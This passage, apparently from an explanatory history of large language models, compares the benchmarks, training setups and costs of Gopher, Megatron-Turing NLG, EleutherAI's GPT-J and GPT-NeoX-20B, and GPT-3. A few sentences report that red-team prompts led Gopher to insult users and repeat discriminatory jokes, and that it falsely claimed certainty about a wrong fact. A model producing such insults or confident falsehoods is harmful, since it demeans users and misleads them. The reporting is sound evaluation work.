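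| LAMBADA, last word of a passage (zero-shot) | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge (64 examples) | 71.2% | 57.1% |

On MMLU, Gopher beat GPT-3 in 55 of the 57 subjects. In September 2021, competitive forecasters had on average expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023, so Gopher was ahead of their forecast. Human experts would score an estimated 89.8%. Gopher's low TriviaQA score fits poorly with its strong exam results, although the results table doesn't show which version of the test each figure comes from.

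Gopher raised the average score from 44.5% to 65.0% on the nine medical tasks with earlier results. On the seven mathematical ones, it raised the average from 35.2% to 36.7% but scored below the earlier results on three of them. It scored 25.0% in abstract algebra and 23.7% in high-school mathematics, where guessing among the four answers gives 25%. In logical reasoning, Gopher improved on eight of the 11 comparable tasks, including a rise from 17.2% to 44.1% on working out dates, but fell eight points short of the record on putting events in order.

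Fact-checking was one of Gopher's strengths. In the FEVER benchmark, models classify claims as supported, refuted or impossible to judge from the available information. Given the relevant evidence and 15 examples, Gopher classified 77.5% of claims correctly, compared with 77.0% for the best system trained specifically for the task. Without the evidence, larger models in the family were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling false claims from those that were impossible to judge. Rae and colleagues concluded that the larger models had more factual knowledge but no deeper understanding of misinformation.

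DeepMind also measured how well Gopher predicted text from 18 parts of the Pile, EleutherAI's open dataset. Gopher did better than GPT-3 on 16 of them. Against Jurassic-1, which has 100 billion fewer parameters, it won eight, lost seven and tied one. Its largest lead was on old books from Project Gutenberg, where it needed 0.656 bits per byte, compared with 0.890 for Jurassic-1 and 1.16 for GPT-3. Books made up 27% of Gopher's training text and only 16% of GPT-3's, which probably explains much of that lead. Gopher did badly on mathematics problems and chat logs, possibly because its tokenizer handled numbers poorly. Some of the Pile's text may have been in MassiveText, since DeepMind trained Gopher before it could filter out text used in this test.

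### Gopher against its smaller relatives

Comparing Gopher with the smaller models shows which abilities depend on size. Gopher beat the best of them by a relative margin of more than 25% on 79 of the 152 tasks and by a smaller margin on 57. On the other 16, it did the same or worse.

Gopher scored 71.6% on RACE-high, a reading comprehension test on which guessing should score 25%. Smaller models trained on the same text, with 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters, scored 27.2%, 26.0% and 30.6%, so training on that text helped little on this test without a much larger model. On abstract algebra, Gopher scored 25.0%, lower than the 7.1-billion-parameter model's 28.0%.

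However, Gopher is 39 times the size of the next-largest model in the family, and DeepMind trained nothing in between. These results can't show whether reading comprehension improves suddenly or gradually with size, or how Gopher would have compared with a model of GPT-3's size trained on MassiveText.

### A year between training and publication

Gopher's model card, a standard summary of how a model was made and what it is for, gives the model's date as December 2020. This fits the dates of the data. DeepMind collected the web pages and code in November 2020, and Rae and colleagues write that the Pile, released at the turn of the year, did not yet exist when they trained the model. So DeepMind had a larger dense model than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI's paper, and nobody outside DeepMind knew about it for another year.

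Testing took up some of that year. The Gopher paper compares the model with MT-NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced only in October 2021, and includes long studies of bias, toxicity and dialogue. But all the evaluations together used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The estimated nine-month delay excludes another three months allowed for testing and describing a finished model.

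DeepMind has not publicly explained the timing. Geoffrey Irving, the paper's last author, said the company kept the weights, code and dataset private to reduce the spread of things that could cause harm "if not aligned further". The delay may well have had the same purpose, though Irving was not talking about the timing.

In the Gopher paper's tests, larger models in the family produced more toxic text when given a toxic prompt, although they also became better at recognizing toxicity. Gopher predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in white-aligned English, and increasing the model's size did not close the gap. A prompt that described Gopher as a respectful assistant largely stopped toxicity from rising with size. But other DeepMind researchers used Gopher to write hostile questions that led the prompted version to insult the user and repeat discriminatory jokes.

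The prompted version of Gopher could hold a conversation, but it was unreliable. Across 1,400 ratings, DeepMind found that people had no preference between its answers and those of a version trained further on dialogue. In one conversation, the prompted version's output named Naomi Osaka as the winner of the 2021 US Open, which Emma Raducanu won, and included a claim to have no doubts about its answers.

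Only DeepMind's own researchers could use Gopher. DeepMind published a detailed account of the training and results, but the model card rules out public access, and DeepMind did not distribute MassiveText or the software used to clean it.

### Splitting Megatron-Turing NLG across a cluster

Microsoft and Nvidia trained MT-NLG on Selene, an Nvidia supercomputer with 560 servers of eight A100 GPUs each. DeepSpeed handled the pipeline and divided the batch, and Megatron-LM split the matrices.

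The model's memory requirements determined how the team split it across GPUs. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* counts 20 bytes per parameter, for a total of 10.6 terabytes. The usual figure is 16 bytes, but the developers also kept the gradients in 32 bits. They split each layer eight ways inside a server and divided the 105 layers into 35 pipeline stages of three layers each. One copy of the model occupied 8 × 35 = 280 GPUs, with about 38 GB of data on each.

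Storing activations only at the boundaries between layers would still have taken another 16.9 TB of memory if each copy of the model had processed the whole batch of 1,920 sequences at once. Processing one sequence at a time and adding up the gradients reduces this to 8.8 GB without changing the batch size.

The team then added more copies of the model to use more of the machine, which left fewer sequences for each copy's pipeline. If each microbatch is one sequence, the formula for idle time, (p − 1)/m, gives:

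| GPUs | Copies of the model | Sequences per copy | Idle time | Measured speed per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,240 | 8 | 240 | 14% | 126 teraFLOP/s |
| 2,800 | 10 | 192 | 18% | 121 teraFLOP/s |
| 3,360 | 12 | 160 | 21% | 113 teraFLOP/s |

The extra idle time should slow each GPU by about 6% between the first row and the last. The measured slowdown was 10%, so other overheads, such as communication, must have grown too. Even so, using 50% more GPUs cut the time per training step from 60.1 to 44.4 seconds.

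GPUs that held the same part of the model in different copies had to average their gradients, so the software also placed them close together on the network where it could.

### Keeping the training stable

A very large model can fail partway through training, when the loss suddenly jumps or stops falling. Microsoft and Nvidia found that this depended on three settings.

- **Learning rate.** The team plotted OpenAI's published learning rates against the sizes of the GPT-3 models and extended the line to 530 billion parameters, which gave 5 × 10⁻⁵. GPT-3's was 6 × 10⁻⁵.
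- **Starting values.** Each output of a layer adds up thousands of products, so a wider layer needs smaller random starting values to keep the sums from growing. The team used a standard deviation of about √(1/(3 × width)), or 0.004 for MT-NLG. With a larger spread, training failed to converge.
- **Adam's memory.** The setting β₂ determines how far back Adam's running average of the squared gradient reaches, roughly 1/(1 − β₂) steps. The team lowered β₂ from 0.99 to 0.95, which shortened the memory from about 100 steps to 20 and reduced spikes in the loss. A shorter memory lets Adam react sooner when gradients suddenly grow.

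DeepMind had similar trouble with Gopher. It used a still lower learning rate, 4 × 10⁻⁵, and capped gradients at a quarter of the limit it used for most of the smaller models. It also tried Adafactor, an optimizer that needs less memory than Adam. Adafactor worked well at 1.4 billion parameters but became unstable at 7.1 billion.

### MT-NLG's training text

Microsoft and Nvidia took about 60% of MT-NLG's training text from the 11 parts of the Pile they considered the best. Another 29% came from two recent Common Crawl snapshots, and the rest from collections of news and stories. The full corpus had 339 billion tokens, and the model trained on 270 billion, counting repeats. It trained on a set of pages linked from Reddit 3.6 times over, but on only half of each Common Crawl snapshot.

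The team filtered Common Crawl pages with OpenAI's method, but less strictly. It lowered the exponent in the filtering formula from 9 to 3, so a page with a quality score of 0 had a one-in-eight chance of staying, compared with one in 512 for GPT-3. This still removed about 80% of the text. The team needed the looser filter to reach its target of about 150 billion tokens, and it judged the result acceptable after reading samples.

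Microsoft and NVIDIA didn't make MT-NLG's weights widely available, but they published the data mixture and the main training settings, and most of the text and software was already public. A team with a few thousand A100s could have built a similar model, which was not true of Gopher because much of its training text was private.

### MT-NLG's scores against GPT-3 and Gopher

These are the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot scores for each model, in per cent:

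| Task | GPT-3 | MT-NLG | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.2 / 72.5 / 86.4 | 76.6 / 73.1 / 87.2 | 74.5 (zero-shot) |
| RACE-high | 45.5 / 45.9 / 46.8 | 47.9 / 48.4 / 47.9 | 71.6 (few-shot) |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 60.5 / 76.7 / 77.5 | 78.2 / 82.5 / 84.8 | |
| Winogrande | 70.2 / 73.2 / 77.7 | 73.0 / 73.7 / 78.9 | 70.2 (zero-shot) |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 / 78.1 / 79.3 | 80.2 / 80.2 / 82.4 | 79.2 (zero-shot) |
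| PIQA | 81.0 / 80.5 / 82.3 | 82.0 / 81.0 / 83.2 | 81.8 (zero-shot) |
| ANLI, whether one text implies another (round 2) | 35.4 / 33.9 / 34.0 | 36.6 / 39.7 / 39.6 | |

MT-NLG beat GPT-3 in all 21 comparisons, by a median of only 1.3 points. The largest lead, almost 18 points on zero-shot BoolQ, is doubtful. AI21 measured 75.9% for GPT-3 on the same task through OpenAI's API, which would reduce the lead to about two points. Prompt wording may account for most of the difference.

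The clearest gains from adding examples to the prompt came on HANS, a test built to catch models that rely on superficial cues, such as shared words, to judge whether one sentence implies another. MT-NLG scored 51.6% with no examples, barely better than guessing, and 73.2% with several. GPT-2's score fell from 54.8% to 49.8% when examples were added. Microsoft and Nvidia didn't test GPT-3 on HANS, so it's unclear how much of this ability was new.

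Specialized models remained far ahead on several tasks. A group of fine-tuned ALBERT models, each with 223 million parameters, scored about 91% on RACE-high.

### What the extra parameters bought

The three models can be roughly compared on the four tasks for which all have zero-shot scores: LAMBADA, Winogrande, HellaSwag and PIQA. GPT-3 averaged 76.6%, Gopher 76.4% and MT-NLG 78.0%. Gopher did no better than GPT-3 despite having 60% more parameters, and MT-NLG, at three times GPT-3's size, scored only 1.4 points higher. DeepMind notes that small models already do well on common-sense tests, which leaves less room for improvement. MT-NLG's gain can't be credited to size alone, because Microsoft and Nvidia also changed the training text and didn't train a smaller model on it for comparison.

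Gopher's much larger gains on MMLU and RACE must therefore have causes besides its extra 105 billion parameters. For MMLU, the training text is a likely one. Four of the six largest websites in MassiveWeb were academic or scientific, although DeepMind had not selected for this, and Gopher improved most in academic subjects. Larger Gopher models also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while larger versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had done worse, which suggests that size was not the only factor.

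The prompt format may also help explain the 24-point gap between Gopher and MT-NLG on RACE. Microsoft and Nvidia, like OpenAI, gave the model a passage and a question, then measured the probability it assigned to each answer as a continuation. They point out that DeepMind used a different format. Nobody published a score for GPT-3 or MT-NLG in DeepMind's format, so the gap is weak evidence of which model is better at reading comprehension.

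Rae and colleagues conclude that both scale and data mattered. Their results support this but don't show how much each contributed, because DeepMind tested its MassiveText filters only on models with 1.4 billion parameters and measured only text prediction, not exam scores.

Gopher's developers also doubted that making ordinary transformers larger was the best way forward. They cited another DeepMind model, with 7 billion parameters, that could look up relevant passages in its training text while making predictions. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with less than a tenth of the training compute.

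In the Gopher family, the loss of models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters roughly followed a power law like the one Kaplan and colleagues had found. On many test sets, the loss of Gopher itself, the largest model, was noticeably higher than that power law predicted. Rae and colleagues suggested that either the trend broke down at this size or they had trained Gopher on too little text. DeepMind's next large model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens.

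## EleutherAI's open models and why they stopped at 20 billion parameters

No organisation that trained a dense model of GPT-3's size in 2021 let outsiders download it. EleutherAI had set out to build one that anyone could download, using volunteers and donated chips. It never reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, but its GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, was the largest dense language model with public weights when it came out in February 2022.

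Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service. Leahy still had free access to Google's TPU chips from an earlier project on GPT-2. A year later, the group recalled that its members hadn't expected to get very far but had little else to do at the height of the pandemic (EleutherAI, 2021). They included doctoral students, a web developer and an undergraduate, and many worked on the models in their spare time. Stella Biderman, later one of the group's leaders, told a US Senate forum that members thought OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 private was holding back research on the model's abilities and biases. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe a laboratory where anyone could watch a project and contribute at every stage.

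### The Pile

OpenAI hadn't released GPT-3's training text, so the group assembled its own. It published the Pile on New Year's Day 2021, with 825 GiB of text from 22 sources:

| Kind of text | Sources |
|---|---|
| Academic, legal and technical writing | Biomedical papers and abstracts, preprints, court opinions, patents, philosophy papers, grant abstracts |
| Web | Common Crawl, pages linked on Reddit, StackExchange, Wikipedia |
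| Prose | Three collections of books |
| Dialogue | Film subtitles, YouTube subtitles, chat logs, Hacker News, the European Parliament |
| Other | Computer code from GitHub, mathematics problems, emails from the energy company Enron |

*The Pile* (2021) repeats some sources to give them extra weight, so one full pass through the dataset is 1,254 GiB. Common Crawl makes up 18% of that, compared with 60% of GPT-3's training text.

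Other developers soon used the Pile too. Microsoft and Nvidia took most of Megatron-Turing NLG's training text from it. Black and colleagues report that AI21 privately confirmed training Jurassic-1 on it. Training on the Pile would help explain why even AI21's smaller model beat GPT-3 at predicting the kinds of text the Pile contains.

### GPT-Neo and GPT-J-6B

EleutherAI trained its first models on TPUs from Google's TPU Research Cloud, a programme that gives researchers free computing time. The two GPT-Neo models had 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The members regarded them as practice for something much larger and left them in storage for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. To the members' surprise, the models attracted a lot of attention, with more than 100,000 downloads by July.

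The larger GPT-Neo scored between 2.6 and 7 points lower than OpenAI's 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on four common tests, although it used about 40% more training compute.

GPT-J-6B, released in June 2021, did much better. Ben Wang wrote new training code for it in JAX, the Google software that DeepMind also used. The model has 28 layers, a width of 4,096 and 6.05 billion parameters. It trained on 402 billion tokens from the Pile, using 256 TPU cores for about five weeks, according to InfoQ (2021). The model's documentation, EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, compares its zero-shot scores with those that OpenAI had published:

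| | GPT-J-6B | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | GPT-3, 13 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 69.7% | 70.3% | 72.5% | 76.2% |
| Winogrande, what a pronoun refers to | 65.3% | 64.5% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation | 66.1% | 67.4% | 70.9% | 78.9% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 76.5% | 78.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.5 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ |

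GPT-J was within 1.5 points of the GPT-3 model of similar size on all four tests, and 4.5 to 12.8 points behind the full GPT-3. Small differences mean little because the two organisations didn't run the tests in exactly the same way, and EleutherAI hadn't removed test questions from the Pile.

### Why Google's TPUs were not enough

GPT-3 took about 21 times as much training compute as GPT-J. A GPT-3-size run would have taken about two years on the 256 TPU cores used for GPT-J, at the same speed. GPT-J's code was also meant for models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

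Google got publicity and testing for its chips. GPT-J's documentation credits Google with providing computing time and early access to a new way of using TPUs. The Brown University student who had replicated GPT-2 through the same programme told Shevlane that Google wanted to test its systems and see more papers that used TPUs. But Google said little publicly about its role. Clark (2021), in *The scaling will continue until performance saturates*, found it "quite mysterious" that the company was helping to reproduce these models without acknowledging it, and wondered whether Google wanted language models to spread across the internet.

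### CoreWeave's offer

On 2 January 2021, a day after publishing the Pile, EleutherAI announced an agreement with CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs. CoreWeave would supply enough GPUs to train "a GPT-3-scale language model". In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, try to distil the model into a smaller one, and publish the weights. Neither side would pay the other. Biderman told members that CoreWeave liked open-source code and wanted to break "Microsoft's monopoly".

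CoreWeave also got engineering help from EleutherAI. Leahy told Shevlane that the company had no machine-learning engineers, so EleutherAI would test the hardware and work out what customers needed to train large models. CoreWeave could then buy more GPUs and rent them out.

CoreWeave and Anlatan, the company behind the story-writing service NovelAI, sold access to the finished GPT-NeoX-20B through a service called GooseAI. CoreWeave advertised prices up to 70% below those of OpenAI's API. EleutherAI (2022) held back the free download for seven days as a thank-you to its donors. CoreWeave (2022) used that week to promote the model on GooseAI.

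The hardware took much longer to arrive than the members had hoped. By July 2021 they had code that they said could train a model with 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide GPU shortage was delaying the cluster. When they got to use it, they spent two weeks getting its network to run well. They trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each, while Naver had used 1,024 A100s for HyperCLOVA.

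### How GPT-NeoX-20B differs from GPT-3

GPT-NeoX-20B has 44 layers and a width of 6,144, so its layers hold 12 × 44 × 6,144² ≈ 19.9 billion parameters. The team couldn't afford to search for good training settings and took many of them from the GPT-3 paper. It used the batch size of the 175-billion-parameter model and a learning rate between those of the 13- and 175-billion-parameter versions. (The text of Black and colleagues' paper prints this rate as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, but the configuration they list has 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, which fits the GPT-3 table.)

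One change from GPT-3 concerns word order. Like Gopher, GPT-NeoX-20B relies on the distance between tokens, but it needs no extra parameters for this. It uses rotary embeddings, which treat pairs of numbers in each query and key as points on a plane and rotate them by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query *q* at position *m* and a key *k* at position *n*, the match between them is

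$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\,k,$$

where R stands for the rotation. The two rotations partly cancel, and only the distance between the tokens remains. Black and colleagues rotated only the first quarter of the numbers, which gave the best balance of speed and quality in their early tests.

The team also rearranged each layer. The attention and feed-forward parts work on the same input instead of one after the other, and the layer adds up the results:

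$$x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

where LN is normalization. When several GPUs share a layer, they can add the two parts together before exchanging anything, so they need one all-reduce in the forward pass instead of two. In GPT-J's code, this had raised training speed by 15%. By mistake, the team gave each part its own separately trained normalization and noticed only when it was too late to restart. Later tests on small models showed no harm.

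The vocabulary is about as large as GPT-3's, but the team built it from the Pile and added tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces. Programmers indent code with spaces, so these additions mean that code takes far fewer tokens to encode.

### The training run

The team split each layer across two GPUs and divided the layers into four pipeline stages, so the model fitted on the eight GPUs of a single server. Each of the 12 servers held a full copy.

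The training run started in autumn 2021. The members wanted to keep every saved version of the model for later research, but the disk was too small, so they had to move files by hand. According to the group's second retrospective, they forgot more than once and the run crashed.

They had planned to stop after one pass through the Pile, about 300 billion tokens. But the loss on held-out text was still falling, so they carried on into a second pass until late January. EleutherAI puts the total at 400 billion tokens in that retrospective. The paper's 150,000 steps of 3.15 million tokens come to 472 billion, and the hardware figures support the higher number:

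$$96 \times (117 \times 10^{12}) \times (1{,}830 \times 3{,}600) \approx 7.4 \times 10^{22}\ \text{operations}.$$

The reported speed was 117 teraFLOP/s per GPU, and training took 1,830 hours. Because the team recomputed activations, each token required about eight operations per parameter, which implies a total of about 460 billion training tokens.

By the usual 6ND rule, the training compute was about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 18% of GPT-3's. The model was trained on about 24 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. Trial runs and testing took the equivalent of another 920 hours on the same machines.

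### GPT-NeoX-20B against GPT-3

Black and colleagues ran the same zero-shot tests on their own models and on those in OpenAI's API, including Curie (probably 6.7 billion parameters) and Davinci (175 billion).

| Task | GPT-J-6B | GPT-NeoX-20B | Curie | Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 68.3% | 72.0% | 69.3% | 75.2% |
| Winogrande | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.9% | 69.9% |
| PIQA | 75.2% | 77.9% | 76.7% | 79.1% |
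| ARC-Easy, easier science questions | 67.0% | 72.3% | 68.2% | 76.2% |
| ARC-Challenge, harder science questions | 34.0% | 38.0% | 33.4% | 43.5% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 17.0% | 25.9% | 19.6% | 40.9% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 23.8% | 57.0% | 2.5% | 76.9% |
| Subtracting two-digit numbers | 21.6% | 68.0% | 7.6% | 58.0% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 8.8% | 9.9% | 0.3% | 34.2% |

Scores within a row can be compared with each other, but not with results from other papers. For instance, OpenAI had reported 64.3% for GPT-3 on TriviaQA with no examples.

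GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher than Curie on 13 of the 16 language tasks that have results for both, and lower than Davinci, the full GPT-3, on 14. It was closest to Davinci on common-sense tests and furthest behind on general knowledge. It did well at arithmetic, possibly because the Pile contains so much mathematics, and beat Davinci at two-digit subtraction. It also did better than Meta's dense 13-billion-parameter model on 22 of 32 tests and worse on four.

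It remains unclear how close GPT-NeoX-20B came to GPT-3 at learning from examples in the prompt. Black and colleagues couldn't afford to run few-shot tests on OpenAI's models. They call their model a powerful few-shot learner because five examples raised its average score by 6 points, compared with 1.8 for Meta's 13-billion-parameter model. But its average hardly changed on the 15 language tasks for which they report scores with and without examples, so the gain must have come from the other tests, which covered arithmetic, mathematics problems and exam questions.

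The group ran all these comparisons with its own open-source software, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which runs the same tests on different models, including those behind a company's API. Small choices in testing can greatly affect scores. On the MMLU exams, for example, a program can check the probability a model assigns to the letter of the right answer or to the answer's full text. EleutherAI found that switching from the letter to the text improved scores about as much as going from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

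When EleutherAI first announced GPT-NeoX-20B, it reported that the model did worse than Meta's on standard language tests, but a bug in the code that merged the model's files had lowered the scores. The paper used the unmerged version.

### Why EleutherAI never trained a 175-billion-parameter model

Cottier counts GPT-NeoX as a failed attempt to replicate GPT-3, and thinks the group lacked the resources. Black told him the group had run short of computing power and probably could have done it if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs. After reading a draft in which Cottier doubted this, Black put the chance of success at 40 to 50%. Cottier also estimates that open training code for GPT-3 would have saved the group about two months, and better access to data about four weeks, which are both short delays compared with the wait for hardware.

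A former participant who comments as cfoster0 disagrees, saying that EleutherAI could have trained a model of GPT-3's size, but many members did not want to speed up a race to build more powerful AI. The 2021 retrospective reproduces a message posted under that name, so the writer was evidently there.

The group couldn't have done it in a reasonable time on the GPUs it used for GPT-NeoX-20B. At the speed it achieved, training 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens would have taken

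$$\frac{8 \times (175 \times 10^9) \times (300 \times 10^9)}{96 \times (117 \times 10^{12})} \approx 3.7 \times 10^7\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 14 months. Finishing in the 76 days that GPT-NeoX-20B took would have required about 550 GPUs. So cfoster0's claim can be true only if the group could have obtained several times as many.

EleutherAI's own publications from the time don't give fear of a race as a reason to stop. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* makes the case for building and releasing a GPT-3-like model:

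- Some safety research requires direct access to a large model's parameters.
- GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so models of that size were safe enough to study.
- The GPT-3 paper had done more than 99% of the damage by showing that such a model was possible. Well-funded organisations could now build their own.

The essay sets the threshold much higher, at something like a quadrillion parameters. Black and colleagues add that releasing GPT-NeoX-20B would contribute little to the most advanced research, because the leading companies already had better models. The same was true of releasing a 175-billion-parameter model in early 2022.

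Still, the essay says it doesn't cover everything members believed, and Black and colleagues write that their argument depends on the circumstances of that release. Many members may well have been uneasy about going further, which would have given them less reason to look for more GPUs. But the GPU shortage is enough to explain why the 2021 run stopped at 20 billion parameters.

After February 2022, EleutherAI also lost the people it would have needed to build a larger model. Leahy started Conjecture, an AI safety company, and Wang and Gao joined OpenAI. In its second retrospective, the group blamed the difficulty of getting volunteers to do boring work and of keeping people who could earn hundreds of thousands of dollars elsewhere. There was also less need for another model. By the end of 2022, the largest freely available model was as big as GPT-3, and EleutherAI felt that others had taken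 over the job of releasing them.

### What people did with the models

GPT-NeoX-20B was smaller than GPT-3 and needed fewer GPUs to run. Black and colleagues recommended two high-end gaming GPUs or one workstation GPU, while GPT-3's weights would fill at least five 80 GB data-centre GPUs. NovelAI used EleutherAI's models to help its customers write stories.

Researchers used EleutherAI's open models for work that a closed model doesn't allow. Black and colleagues cite a study by Razeghi and others that found a strong correlation between how often particular numerical equations appear in the Pile, GPT-J's training text, and GPT-J's accuracy on them. This suggests that the model's arithmetic relied a good deal on examples it had seen in training. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the study for GPT-3, because it required access to the model's training text. Other researchers used open models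 to study how much training text a model memorizes and where in the network it stores facts.

EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* reported that 20 researchers could now work there full-time. EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet* explained that the group could finally do the research for which it had wanted large models. EleutherAI had already released Pythia, a set of smaller models for studying how language models change during training.

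In late 2026, EleutherAI listed 15 full- and part-time staff and reported more than 100 million downloads of its models. It was working on safeguards that survive when someone retrains an open model, and on failures such as deception and flattery. It had released the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed training text, in June 2025. The Evaluation Harness may have outlasted the models it was first used to compare; EleutherAI now describes it as the standard tool for testing open models.

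## How much computing power a GPT-3-scale model took, and who had it

EleutherAI had code that its members believed could train a 175-billion-parameter model, but it didn't have enough GPUs to run it. Naver, Nvidia and Google owned more than enough chips. Repeating GPT-3's final training run on 2021 chips cost a few million dollars, which was too much for volunteers and most university groups. Many companies could have afforded it but never tried.

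### From operations to days and dollars

GPT-3's final run took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose a company repeats it on 1,000 of Nvidia's A100s, each with a peak speed of 312 teraFLOP/s. Real runs are much slower than that, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Utilization is the share of the peak speed that goes into useful operations. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates it from the number of tokens a system processes per second, so recomputing activations doesn't count as useful work. At 30% utilization, the cluster delivers

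$$1{,}000 \times (312 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.30 \approx 9.4 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP/s},$$

and the run takes

$$\frac{3.15 \times 10^{23}}{9.4 \times 10^{16}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 39\ \text{days}.$$

The run took about 935,000 GPU-hours. In his 2022 case studies, Ben Cottier used a Google Cloud price of $2.93 per hour for an A100, and at that price the run would cost about $2.7 million. A customer who committed to a year paid 37% less, or $1.7 million for this run. Cottier also assumed that a company with its own chips pays about 30% of the rental price, which would be $0.8 million.

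Using 2,000 GPUs would halve the time and leave the bill unchanged, provided that utilization stayed the same. Utilization itself varied widely between teams:

| Utilization | Who reached it | Days on 1,000 A100s | Cost at $2.93 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Naver, with HyperCLOVA | 58 | $4.1 million |
| 28% | EleutherAI, with GPT-NeoX-20B | 42 | $2.9 million |
| 34% | Narayanan and colleagues, testing GPT-3's design in 2021 | 35 | $2.4 million |
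| 55% | *MegaScale*, in 2024 | 21 | $1.5 million |

*MegaScale* reached 55% of peak computing throughput on 12,288 GPUs, fast enough to train a 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens in 1.75 days.

Without the right software, extra chips may not shorten training at all. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that training with fully divided ZeRO alone would take 74 days on either 768 or 1,536 A100s. At the same hourly price per chip, the larger cluster would cost $8 million instead of $4 million. With their own combination of methods, doubling the cluster nearly halved the time.

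The generation of chip matters even more. At 30% utilization, the same run would need:

| Chip | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | Days on 1,000 chips | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, which OpenAI used | 125 | 97 | $2.93 | $6.8 million |
| A100 | 312 | 39 | $2.93 | $2.7 million |
| H100 | 989 | 12 | $1.50 to $3.00 | $0.4 to $0.9 million |

Cottier found that Google charged about the same for a V100 as for an A100 in 2022, so the table gives both the same price. Followers who started a year after OpenAI could therefore buy the same computation for well under half the price. The H100 row uses the price range Epoch AI assumed in 2026 for the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed.

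### What GPT-3 and OPT-175B cost

Cottier estimated the actual costs of GPT-3 and of OPT-175B, the model Meta built in 2022 to replicate it. Rethink Priorities gives these figures, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing for the project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
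| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Cottier calculated the cost of the final runs much as above, from operations, utilization and an hourly price. He multiplied this by about three, with an interval of two to five, to cover the whole project, including experiments, failed runs and testing. He based the multiplier partly on the opinion of one researcher at an AI company, who thought that preliminary work almost certainly takes at least as much compute as the final run and wouldn't have been shocked by ten times as much for a team learning from scratch. The totals in the table are more than three times the cost of the final runs, probably because Cottier multiplied whole ranges of values and the high ones pull up the average.

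The core teams include people who built the model or ran its main benchmarks, according to the contributions listed in each paper. Cottier left out people who worked only on bias, toxicity or social impact.

By these estimates, OPT-175B's final run cost one-seventh as much as GPT-3's. Rethink Priorities attributes part of the drop to the A100, which it considers up to six times as efficient as the V100. That figure is probably too high, because it counts the A100's larger memory as well as its speed, and extra memory doesn't reduce the number of operations. Narayanan and colleagues' figures imply that one A100 does the work of about three V100s. The rest of the gap may come from the price OpenAI paid for its chips or from an error in the GPT-3 estimate, whose upper bound is nearly seven times its lower bound.

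### Staff, data and the price of owning a cluster

Cottier estimated that total computing costs for the average GPT-3-like project were 16 times the cost of labour, with an interval of 3 to 81. He put salaries at $1.7 million and the cost of producing GPT-3's raw training text at $660,000.

The 16-to-1 ratio now looks too high. Re-examining GPT-3 and OPT-175B along with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that research staff made up 29% to 49% of development costs, or 19% to 33% without company shares. A 16-to-1 ratio would put the staff share at 6%. The 2022 estimate counted only salaries, while the later one added benefits and shares, for a median of $330,000 per person per year. It also priced chips by the value they lost during the project, which is usually less than the cost of renting them.

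The later method also shows why a cluster costs so much more to buy than to use. Cottier and colleagues assume that AI chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones appear. In the 39-day example, the 1,000 A100s would lose only about 3.4% of their value. The company would still have to pay the full price up front, and could recover the other 96.6% only by using the chips for something else or selling them. Across many models, buying the hardware cost 10 to 100 times as much as the value used up in training. A company like Naver could justify the purchase because it had years of other work for its supercomputer, but a startup with one model to train was better off renting.

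### Computing before the final run

Costs that count only the final run can leave out most of the spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total spending on computing for research with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models:

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
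|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

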